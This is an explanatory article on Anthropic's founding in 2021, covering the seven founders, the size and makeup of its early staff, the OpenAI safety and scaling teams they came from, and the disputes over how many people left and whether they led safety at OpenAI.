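# Anthropic's founders and first-year hires, 2021

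## What was Anthropic in its first year, and what kinds of work did it need people for?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude language models. People who had just left OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3 and later ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and it ended that day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). In 2021 it was a small research group with no product.

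The founders came from a company that already employed people to work on AI safety, and they wanted the new one to give safety clearer priority. The mix of disciplines, skills and previous employers among Anthropic's early staff is therefore some evidence of what the founders thought safety research required.

### From the departures to April 2022

- December 2020: Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, told colleagues that he was leaving. OpenAI (2020) made the news public on 29 December and wrote that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project with less product development and more research. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team, left the same month.
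- January 2021: The group founded Anthropic. The month comes from a footnote in the company's 2026 stock-market prospectus, which Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports. It was the middle of the pandemic, and Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and the company's president, recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that they met in backyards, masked and six feet apart.
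- 28 May 2021: The company announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, its first large sale of shares to outside investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round.
- August 2021: Olah gave the size of the company as 17 people, still without an office, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.
- December 2021: The first papers appeared. One was about training a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and another about working out mathematically what small language models compute.
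- April 2022: The company raised a further $580 million, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic described itself in the announcement as a team of "around 40 people" with an office in San Francisco. The month comes from Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, who puts the staff at about 50 by that summer.

Anthropic grew quickly, which affects how to read the later evidence. Olah counted 17 people, and Daniela Amodei said there were about 35 in March 2022, so the company roughly doubled in the seven months after his interview came out. More than half of the roughly 40 people who worked there in April 2022 had joined since his count.

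Dario Amodei said in the 2022 interview that the group left because they had been making a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety inside a larger organisation, and came to want an organisation devoted entirely to it. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, Financial Times, 2021), as quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, cited two people familiar with the split who said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Later press reports also cite personal grievances and conflicts over status, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*.

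### What the company proposed to study

In its May 2021 announcement, Anthropic (2021) said it aimed to make large AI models more reliable, develop techniques and tools to make them easier to interpret, and tie human feedback more closely into their development and deployment. Dario Amodei said the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term".

All three aims required large models to study, and this shaped the staff the company needed. Olah told 80,000 Hours that large models have safety problems that small ones lack. Some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions that other evidence suggested they could answer correctly. The problem didn't show in smaller models because they struggled to say anything coherent. He estimated that researchers who study other people's models work one to three years behind the newest ones. The lag might shrink to six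 months or a year at a company that trains large models but keeps its safety researchers apart from the training effort. It was worst at universities, where a lab might own a couple of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for training). He proposed putting safety research and large-model training in one team.

A safety company that trains large models may also speed up the race to build them. Olah had "a lot of sympathy" for this objection but thought the gain to safety research outweighed the risk, a judgement he could not test in advance. Anthropic's plan to train large models meant it had to hire people who could build them.

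The company also credited its team with seven earlier pieces of research. Three were about the growth of models: GPT-3, scaling laws, and "AI & Compute", which found that the computing power behind the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Two were studies of the insides of networks that process images. The other two were *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out practical research problems, and *Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration of training a model on people's choices between its outputs. The company did not put names against the items, and the projects had other authors who did not move to Anthropic. The list therefore shows which kinds of experience the team could draw on but gives little indication of how many people had each.

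The announcement ended with a call for "researchers, engineers, and operational experts", again without numbers. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that researchers wrote code and engineers contributed to research. In the field, someone who does both is usually called a research engineer. Research engineers build the software for machine-learning experiments and often design the experiments too. Operations covers what any organisation has to set up, and Dario Amodei's examples were an office and a human resources department.

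### Four kinds of technical work

Daniela Amodei described training large models as a central pillar of the company, with safety research wound around it like a helix. Her brother Dario thought of the models as close to infrastructure, blank at first and valuable for what people then do with them. Four kinds of technical work follow from these descriptions.

Scaling research is the study of scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's error and its size, its training data and the computing power used. Olah described one as a straight line on a plot of loss (for a language model, its error in predicting the next piece of text) against model size, with both axes logarithmic. Such a line represents a power law, $L = aN^{-b}$, where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to measurements. A scaling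 researcher trains a series of models from small to large, changing as little else as possible, then fits the line and forecasts the loss of a bigger model before anyone pays to train it. The researcher also looks for abilities that do not follow the line. In Dario Amodei's example, a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion succeeded 70 or 80 per cent of the time, although the loss had fallen smoothly in between. The work requires experimental design, statistics and enough programming to run many training jobs at once.

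Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Researchers use many such choices to train a second network, the preference model, which gives any answer a score $r$. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so equal scores mean even odds. The researchers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Much of the work is practical, such as writing instructions for the people who compare answers, building the interface they use, and reading many samples to catch bad answers that score well. Olah wanted to know whether that last problem grows or shrinks as models get larger and receive more feedback, which would connect this work to scaling research. RLHF needs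 people with experience in machine-learning experiments, people who can build interfaces, and people who word questions carefully.

Interpretability is research into what the internal parts of a neural network compute. A researcher takes one artificial neuron, collects the inputs that activate it most strongly, guesses what it detects, and then traces its connections to see how it does so. In an image model called CLIP, Olah's team at OpenAI had found a neuron that responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". When the method works, he said, researchers understand a piece of a network well enough to write its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, by hand. But the largest piece that anyone had understood this well had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The work suits people who are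 fluent in mathematics and willing to study one small part of a network for weeks. Researchers also need good visualisations, and in 2021 the company was advertising for a data visualisation specialist. Olah compared the role of these tools to that of glassware in early chemistry.

Training infrastructure is the software and computer clusters needed to train a large model across many chips. Olah called Anthropic's cluster "basically a supercomputer" and split the work on it into two kinds. Infrastructure engineers keep the machines running and build the tools researchers use to access them, so they need to know networking and Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers. Systems researchers, as he called them, decide how to divide a model among the chips. The model's arithmetic is largely the multiplication of very large tables of numbers, and they work out which chip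 holds which part of each table, when the chips exchange results, and how long data takes to move between different kinds of memory. They need experience with distributed systems and low-level hardware, but Olah thought a newcomer could learn the machine learning on the job.

In the summer of 2021 researchers were still running the cluster themselves, "playing at knowing what they're doing" in Olah's words. The company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on it, a large bill for a firm that had raised $124 million. Olah estimated that a good engineer in either role could improve reliability or efficiency by at least a tenth, and so save millions. He was making a recruiting pitch, so the estimate may be generous, but half that improvement would still save millions.

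### The evidence on early staff, and its limits

There is no public list of the people who worked at Anthropic in 2021. The closest substitute is the author lists of its papers, but these usually omit people who handled payroll, recruitment or the office. The company was also growing so fast that someone named on an April 2022 paper may have joined after 2021. Start dates need to be checked individually, where people have published them.

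Job advertisements show the people Anthropic wanted, who may differ from the people it hired. For example, Olah described a security expert as essential in August 2021, and said that candidates tended to be either too specialised or managers who wanted a team to lead. In March 2022 Daniela Amodei was still asking security engineers to apply.

The interviews are more informative but less impartial. Olah and the Amodeis were describing their own company to audiences they hoped to recruit from, and their hosts had ties to the company or an interest in its work. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Its interviewer encouraged listeners to consider working at Anthropic. Tallinn, who led the company's first funding round, had co-founded another host, the Future of Life Institute. These connections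 are a reason for caution about remarks on culture and motive, and about lists of staff backgrounds that give no counts. They don't make the figures of 17 and 35 suspect, since the speakers had little to gain by distorting them.

It is uncertain how many people left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and in the first months of 2021 to start Anthropic. OpenAI described them vaguely as a "handful". Daniela Amodei spoke of seven people who moved together, while eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says Dario Amodei left with his sister and "a dozen other" employees. Both may be right if the seven were only the first to move or those with the title of co-founder.

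Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines founders for a legal purpose, so it does not settle who was there at the start. It names seven co-founders, the Amodeis and five others, who together control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the shareholder vote. Ben Mann, an engineer who had worked on GPT-3, is not among them, yet Dina reports from the same filing that he has been part of Anthropic since its founding. Any early operations staff are harder to find, since they would not be among the seven or, usually, named on the papers.

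## Whom did OpenAI's safety teams employ before the split?

OpenAI's safety staff grew from two people in mid-2017 to several small teams by the end of 2020. Most were machine-learning researchers. A growing number of engineers joined them from 2018, and a few theorists supplied many of the ideas. Applicants had to show that they could make machine-learning experiments work, usually through a doctorate, though the teams did not require one.

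### From two people to several teams

Dario Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in about July 2016. A year later he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the safety team was himself and Paul Christiano, and that a third person would start within weeks. OpenAI had about 55 staff at the time. Christiano, the team's theorist, finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, in 2017, according to Filan (2021). TIME calls him one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two men also did what Amodei called "a little bit of strategy stuff", such as encouraging AI organisations to cooperate. By November 2017 Amodei's title was Team Lead for Safety Research, according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017).

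In the autumn of 2018 OpenAI's safety team was "like six people", with a couple more about to join, according to Daniel Ziegler, a member of the team. Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed him and Catherine Olsson in *PhD or programming?*. Olsson, who had worked at OpenAI as a software engineer on game-playing systems before moving to the research group Google Brain, called the safety group "Dario's team". She and Ziegler mentioned three other members, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Josh Achiam. Ziegler said that most of the projects had occupied one researcher, or one and a half, but that about four people were now training language models from human feedback.

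That work later got its own team, Reflection, led by Christiano. It had seven members in the autumn of 2020, more than the whole safety team had two years earlier. Apart from the interpretability researchers, it was OpenAI's main group working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Olsson said in the 2018 interview that Chris Olah, who went on to lead the interpretability team, had just announced his move from Google Brain to OpenAI.

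The people who studied scaling are harder to classify. Danny Hernandez helped to measure the growth in computing power behind the largest training runs, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish were the first two of ten authors on the January 2020 scaling laws paper. The author list overstates the group's size because it includes Alec Radford, who developed the first GPT models, and Jeff Wu, who was in Reflection by that autumn. None of this work was about safety in the narrow sense, but Ziegler and his colleagues could not try their feedback methods on natural language without models that could already write reasonable text.

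Jack Clark led OpenAI's policy work, and his colleagues included Miles Brundage and the philosopher Amanda Askell. Their papers often had co-authors from universities and research institutes, so the author lists don't reliably show how many policy staff OpenAI had.

### The names on the papers

Papers name more members of the technical teams than the interviews do. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on people's choices between continuations of a text and between summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on summaries and uses larger models. The table lists these two papers, two earlier ones and *Zoom In*, the first article in Circuits, the interpretability team's series on image-recognition networks.

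| Paper | Authors | Number at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman, Dan Mané | 1 of 6 |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) | Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei | 3 of 6 |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving | 8 of 8 |
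| *Zoom In* (2020) | Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov, Shan Carter | 6 of 6 |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano | 9 of 9 |

*Concrete Problems* had six authors, and only Schulman worked at OpenAI when it came out. Amodei, Olah and Mané were at Google, Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, and Christiano was one at Berkeley. Amodei was therefore already writing with Christiano and Olah, who both later led safety teams at OpenAI, before the company had a safety team.

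The 2017 paper was a joint project with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where Leike, Martic and Legg worked. People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, and after a few hundred choices, which took about half an hour, the robot could do a backflip. The safety team already relied on help from outside it. Brown, for example, co-wrote the paper but was not part of the two-man safety team that Amodei described a month later.

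Excluding the three DeepMind researchers, 17 people signed the four papers other than *Concrete Problems*. This is a rough estimate of how many people at OpenAI did feedback or interpretability research at some point before the split, and it could be too high or too low. The count includes Radford and Amodei, who signed the 2020 summarisation paper but did not belong to Reflection, and Irving, who left for DeepMind in 2019. It leaves out Achiam, who was on the safety team in 2018 but signed none of the five papers.

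According to Stiennon and colleagues, the names of Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and Ziegler are in random order, and Voss and Lowe worked on the project full time for most of its length. The project therefore took up much of the time of at least six people, plus Christiano as team leader. Two years earlier, a typical safety project had one or two people.

The author order of the 2019 paper indicates that building and running experiments counted as research. Ziegler, who had joined as the team's first research engineer about a year earlier, shared first authorship with Stiennon. Irving and Christiano, who had supplied much of the underlying theory, came last, a position that in machine learning often goes to senior researchers.

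### What applicants had to show

Amodei told Wiblin that safety researchers needed a very strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety. He thought plenty of people had the interest, but too few had the machine-learning talent. OpenAI did not lower its technical standard for people who wanted to work on safety. Amodei also thought that people who understood machine learning more deeply tended to understand the safety problems better, as long as they thought about them at all.

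This reflected Amodei's view, as a blogger summarized it in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), that people could work on safety productively in the same way as on any other area of machine learning. The main alternative was theoretical alignment work, which uses argument and mathematics rather than experiments on trained models. The best-known organization doing this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Amodei was "pretty suspicious" of research that could not be checked against experiments, because he thought people doing it easily fool themselves. He didn't reject formal methods, but he expected them to be more useful once researchers understood how they fitted with neural networks. His closest colleague, Christiano, was a theorist, and Amodei praised him for connecting clear thinking about the problem to current AI.

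Most recruits came from doctoral programmes. Amodei said OpenAI hired from them because its staff knew many of the professors, and he named Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford and Montreal. He was keenest to interview students with impressive first-author papers. Some recruits joined after a year or two of a doctorate and an internship.

The subject of the degree mattered less. OpenAI had staff from neuroscience, mathematics, physics and other parts of computer science. Amodei had a physics doctorate and had done no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. He nevertheless saw no reason for a young student who wanted to do machine learning to take a doctorate in anything else. His example of someone without credentials was Olah, who had no degree and had gone straight to Google. He said such applicants had to show more technical ability than others.

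He suggested that people test themselves at home by coding a model from a recent paper and getting it to work quickly. This was a good proxy for OpenAI's test for applicants and for the job itself, since he reckoned that such work took up more than half of a researcher's time.

Ziegler studied computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he researched formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves correctly. He started a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford but went on leave after two weeks. Later he spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interviews. Achiam had published a list of about fifty important papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Ziegler read one or two a day with a housemate and reproduced a handful. OpenAI hired him, and MIRI also made him an offer.

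Both he and Olsson thought that other people could do the same. His case shows that OpenAI would hire someone with almost no record in machine learning, but it is weaker evidence that many others could follow him. He was not a typical programmer, since Stanford had admitted him to one of the best programmes in the field on the strength of his undergraduate research.

### Why the teams wanted engineers

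Ziegler estimated that about three-quarters of a machine-learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: writing models, running experiments, adjusting settings and fixing bugs. Researchers also had to keep up with the literature and think of new directions. On the safety team, the line between the two jobs was "pretty fluid". He mostly built the research scientists' ideas, but he often chose the next experiment himself.

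His arrival also let Christiano and Irving spend more time on theory. He thought that if OpenAI had not hired him, the team would have gone without that research engineer for at least another six months. This is his own opinion of his value, but it fits with the team's next step, which was to advertise for a general software engineer who needed no machine learning experience. The work would include building a website to collect human judgments, speeding up training and managing the growing number of experiments. Olsson made the broader point that some safety problems were ready for engineers while others still needed a researcher to define the question.

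Two years later, Christiano's *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* (2020) advertised for machine-learning engineers and researchers to join Reflection, a team of seven that planned to add one or two people over the following months. Strong engineers who wanted to learn machine learning could apply, but Christiano described a background in it as "very helpful" and made no promises about how the team would handle applicants without one in that round. He did not ask for a degree. The standard was still more demanding than for the 2018 software post, though the jobs were different.

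The advertisement also gives the most detailed account of the team's daily work. Members wrote and maintained the code for experiments on large language models, and wanted each version to serve as a base for six to twelve months. They supervised training runs, worked out why a model was learning badly, and designed experiments to answer questions about it. They also wrote software to distribute work among about 70 people who supplied human judgments. For example, a program might pick a passage from a book, collect several people's answers to questions about it, run a language model on those answers, and send the result to someone else to assess. Most members did some of these tasks, and everyone could help decide what the team worked on.

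Christiano put about 60 per cent of the team's work at the time into extending its methods to tasks too hard for people to judge directly, such as summarising more text than a person has time to read. Another 20 per cent went into applying the simpler methods to the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling. The remaining 20 per cent covered conceptual research and experiments in which people debated each other. If staff were divided in the same proportions, about one and a half of the team's seven people would have done that last share. Most of the work was therefore experimental, even though a theorist led the team.

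### The search for social scientists

All this research depended on people's judgments, and machine-learning researchers had no particular training in how people make them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that this was a serious gap. If people give biased or mistaken answers about what they want, a model that learns perfectly from those answers will still do the wrong thing. The language models of 2019 were also too weak to show how a training method would work on difficult questions about values.

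In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method is only useful if true answers tend to win, which depends heavily on the judge. To test whether they do, Irving and Askell proposed experiments without any machine learning, in which people would take the place of the AI systems.

OpenAI staff had already tried debate informally, with mixed results. In one game, two people who could see a photograph argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could check only a single pixel per debater. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each side 15 seconds to list as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast, whereas a machine might not. In another trial, two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and even the layperson who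 had been in the room believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert had not noticed. In a later debate about quantum computers, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side.

Irving and Askell concluded that they needed people who knew how to design such experiments. They admitted that they could not specify all the experiments themselves because they lacked experience outside machine learning. They wanted social scientists with experience in human cognition, behaviour and ethics, and thought experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, social psychology, neuroscience and law could all be relevant. In the long run they imagined a project with thousands or tens of thousands of human judges and many social scientists to study them. Alongside the article, OpenAI announced in *AI safety needs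 social scientists* (2019) that it was hiring social scientists to do this research full time. Several of its researchers had also helped organise a workshop with social scientists at Stanford.

Later that year the feedback researchers ran into this kind of problem. Ziegler and colleagues paid an outside company, Scale AI, to find people who would choose the best of four texts. These workers made the same choice as the researchers 46 per cent of the time when judging summaries and 38 per cent when judging positive tone. The researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, and random guessing would produce 25 per cent agreement. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences from the original article, and the workers liked the results, possibly because copying let them quickly check that a summary was accurate.

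Reflection dealt with this by managing the workers more closely. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for the workers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback on their judgments. The workers then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). The gap between the two groups had closed, although these figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2019, because people now chose between two summaries and guessing would give 50 per cent.

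The improvement weakens the case for social scientists a little, since a machine-learning team had solved the immediate problem through careful management. But summaries of short posts were an easy case, because the researchers could read the posts and judge the summaries themselves. Irving and Askell were concerned with questions on which nobody could do that. In the autumn of 2020, Reflection was still running debates between people, but despite the plan to hire social scientists, the team's advertisement sought only machine-learning engineers and researchers.

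### The mix in late 2020

Reflection had seven people, and *Zoom In* suggests that interpretability had about six, so the two technical safety teams had roughly 13 people, though it is uncertain how many of Olah's co-authors worked for him full time. Judging by their published work, nearly all of them did experiments or built tools for running them. The sources clearly identify only Christiano as a theorist by training.

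Physicists were prominent in the related work on scaling, where Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish all had physics doctorates. At least three people worked on policy, and probably more. OpenAI said publicly that it intended to hire social scientists, but no count of them has been published.

The 13 can't be divided neatly into researchers and engineers. Author lists don't give job titles, and titles meant little on a team where an engineer could be first author and a scientist spent most of the week writing code. There is also no full record of their degrees. Of the 17 people credited on the feedback and interpretability papers, at least two, Olah and Ziegler, had no doctorate. Olah led the interpretability team, and Ziegler was joint first author of the feedback team's main 2019 paper.

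## Who were the founders, and had they been safety researchers?

In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic treats seven people as its co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Dario Amodei, Brown and Olah had all published technical research on AI safety before they left OpenAI, but only Olah was still doing it as his main job in 2020. Dario Amodei and Brown had gone on to build GPT-3, Kaplan and McCandlish studied scaling laws, Clark worked on policy, and Daniela Amodei was a manager. People still argue about whether this group was OpenAI's safety leadership, and much of that argument is about whether scaling research is a kind of safety research.

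### Seven careers

Dario Amodei became Anthropic's chief executive. He earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and was a senior research scientist at Google Brain before he moved to OpenAI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dario Amodei*. He led OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, then led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as director of research and later as vice president. The forum also credits him as a co-creator of ChatGPT, but OpenAI released it almost two years after he left, so the credit can only refer to his earlier work on the GPT models and on human feedback.

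His sister Daniela became president. She had studied English literature, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), and worked at the payments company Stripe before OpenAI. Her last post at OpenAI was vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Her job title suggests that she managed people who did safety research, but she does not appear to have done any herself, since her name is not on OpenAI's main safety papers.

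Tom Brown was an engineer. His entry in The Org, an online staff directory, lists a master's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in computer science and in brain and cognitive sciences. He co-founded Grouper, a start-up that arranged drinks between groups of friends, and was its chief technology officer. At Google Brain he designed attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. At OpenAI he led the engineering of GPT-3, and he is the first of the 31 authors on its paper. He also co-wrote two of the papers on learning from human feedback, in 2017 and 2019.

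Jack Clark was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI, where he became policy director. OpenAI's policy staff worked on questions such as whether to publish a model that other people could misuse, and concern about misuse led the company to hold back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019. Clark continued to work on policy at Anthropic.

Jared Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University when he started at OpenAI in 2019, according to LabIndex's *Jared Kaplan*. He still listed the university as an affiliation on the scaling laws paper a year later. Sam McCandlish, another physicist, was a research lead at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, according to NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*. The GPT-3 paper's contribution notes credit both men with initially predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with applying their research on scaling laws to help decide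 how large to make the model and its training data.

Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI and has led it at Anthropic since. Before OpenAI, he worked at Google Brain and co-founded *Distill*, a journal for clear explanations of machine learning, according to NeuronFeed's *Chris Olah*. His OpenAI team published *Zoom In* in *Distill*.

The founders' first jobs at Anthropic are easier to establish than their first titles, which probably mattered little in a company of 17 people. McCandlish, for example, has been both chief science officer and chief technology officer, and it is unclear which came first. Kaplan is now the chief science officer, and Brown the chief compute officer.

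A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), lists three people with doctorates, a former journalist and a university dropout among the seven founders. The three with doctorates are Dario Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish, and the dropout is presumably Olah. Most of the founders therefore had no doctorate, although Dario Amodei had recruited mainly from doctoral programmes when he ran OpenAI's safety team. The founders already knew what their colleagues could do, so they had less need of a degree as evidence.

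### Seven, eight, eleven or fifteen

Anthropic has usually counted seven founders. Dina, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that Dario Amodei gave that number at a Bloomberg event in 2024 and that seven people appeared in a company video that December called "A conversation with our cofounders". The prospectus lists the same seven as the only members of the Founder LLC, which casts the founders' votes.

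Ben Mann would be the eighth. In about 2016 he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, and decided he had to join OpenAI. There he became the second author of the GPT-3 paper. He also gave demonstrations to Microsoft while OpenAI was seeking its investment, and helped move GPT-3 onto Microsoft's systems. He described all this in a July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025).

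In a footnote on page 248 of its prospectus, Anthropic writes that Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder", but that he does not belong to the Founder LLC and that its other references to co-founders exclude him. Twelve days before the filing, the company called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it announced the opening of its Singapore office. After the filing, a spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder and that his role had not changed. The footnote therefore settles who votes, but not whether Mann was a founder in the ordinary sense. He has a good claim to be one, since he was there from January 2021. Guo, Ao, Segal and colleagues (2026) list him with the other seven in a profile of the company for Contrary Research.

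The figure of eleven comes from an AI Business article published on 2 June 2021, a few days after Anthropic announced its first big funding round. It counts former OpenAI employees on Anthropic's staff, whether or not they were founders. The article names the two Amodeis, four other founders (McCandlish, Brown, Clark and Mann), and five people who were not founders, including Amanda Askell and Catherine Olsson. It leaves out the founders Kaplan and Olah. AI Business wrote that "at least" nine people had joined the Amodeis, and it seems to have relied on what employees had made public about their jobs, which would explain the omissions.

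Olsson had left OpenAI for Google Brain by 2018, which also conflicts with the headline's claim that all 11 left OpenAI together. Removing Olsson from the list and adding Kaplan and Olah gives 12 people who probably left around the end of 2020.

The highest count of people who left, including Dario Amodei, is 15. Guo and colleagues write that he left in December 2020 and that "14 other researchers", including his sister, eventually left to join Anthropic. The wording is loose, since Daniela Amodei was not a researcher and "eventually" could include people who moved months later. The closest press figure is 14, which eWeek took from the Wall Street Journal and which counts Dario Amodei, his sister and a dozen others. One person who left a little later could account for the difference.

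These larger counts are close to each other. Twelve people can be identified by name, and the other two estimates are 14 and 15, so the seven founders were roughly half of the people who left OpenAI to start the company. Their careers are good evidence about Anthropic's first leaders but weaker evidence about the whole group.

### Nearly equal shares

The founders' shareholdings in the prospectus are some evidence of how they organised themselves. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their holdings on 30 September 2026. Each founder owned roughly 1.4 per cent of the company. Brown had the most, with 244.2 million shares, and McCandlish had about 5 per cent fewer, the lowest total, with 231.8 million. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, came sixth with 240.6 million, but would have come first if the comparison had included 4.6 million shares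 that he had put into charitable funds.

The seven founders most likely divided the company equally, or almost equally, near the start, although chief executives who bring together a founding team often keep a larger stake. The evidence is indirect, because the figures date from more than five years later and the founders could have given away or sold shares in between. But if they had started with very different stakes, those stakes would probably not have ended up this close.

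If the founders did divide the equity equally, they valued policy and management as highly as research. Clark and Daniela Amodei each held about as much as the people who had designed and trained GPT-3. As Lichtenberg points out, the prospectus does not disclose Mann's stake, so it is impossible to tell whether he also had an equal share.

### The case that they led safety at OpenAI

Mann made the strongest version of this claim in his 2025 interview, saying that the people who left were "basically the leads of all safety teams at OpenAI". They had come to feel that safety was not the company's top priority. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to say the company had three tribes (safety, research and start-up) that had to keep one another in check. Mann thought this was the wrong way to run an organisation whose whole mission was to make the arrival of advanced AI safe.

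The founders' previous jobs support much of what he said. Dario Amodei had built OpenAI's safety team, and Olah led interpretability there until he left. Daniela Amodei had "safety" in her title, and Clark directed policy, which included the risks of misuse.

Several of the founders had published safety research before starting Anthropic. *Concrete Problems*, *Zoom In* and the three papers on human feedback include OpenAI's best-known safety research before the split, and each has at least one future founder among its authors. Dario Amodei co-wrote four of the five, and Brown and Olah co-wrote two each.

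But "all" is too strong. Paul Christiano, who led Reflection in the autumn of 2020, did not go to Anthropic, though he later served for a time as a trustee of the body that helps oversee it. Mann may have been thinking of Daniela Amodei, whose title suggests that she was also responsible for Reflection. But Olah was the only founder among those who led technical safety teams day to day in late 2020. Mann was also speaking four and a half years later, as a senior member of a company that promotes itself as safety-focused.

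### The case that they built GPT-2 and GPT-3

The journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* gives the fullest account of the founders' other work. According to Hao, Dario Amodei came to large language models through safety research. After his team's work with simulated robots, he wanted to try human feedback on something closer to human values. Language was the obvious choice, but Alec Radford's GPT-1 was too limited. Amodei and other safety researchers worked with Radford to train larger and larger models, ending with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

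By then Amodei had begun to think that scaling up language models might be the fastest route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand graphics processors, and he wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. At the time, people called a model large if a few dozen chips had trained it. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some argued that growing in smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei did not change his mind, and OpenAI's other leaders backed him. Soon afterwards they made him vice president of research. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

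Five of the seven founders (all except Olah and Daniela Amodei) co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and four co-wrote the scaling laws paper. Scaling was Kaplan and McCandlish's main research at OpenAI. Brown led the engineering of GPT-3, then the largest language model anyone had described. By the time they left OpenAI, most of the technical founders were better known for their work on capabilities than for their work on safety.

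Critics within the AI safety community go further and argue that the founders were in practice capability researchers, people who work to make AI more powerful, and that safety was a poor justification for what they did. These critics say the publications also did harm, because the scaling laws paper showed competitors that larger models would keep improving and GPT-3 proved it. Hao's reporting partly supports this. GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into large language models, and it alarmed researchers at Google and at Meta, then called Facebook. Executives at Google and Meta were slower to react, and most of the large investments came only after ChatGPT.

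That delay weakens one defence of GPT-3, that somebody else would soon have built it anyway. If executives at Google and Meta were reluctant to pay for such models even after seeing one work, they were probably not close to building one on their own initiative.

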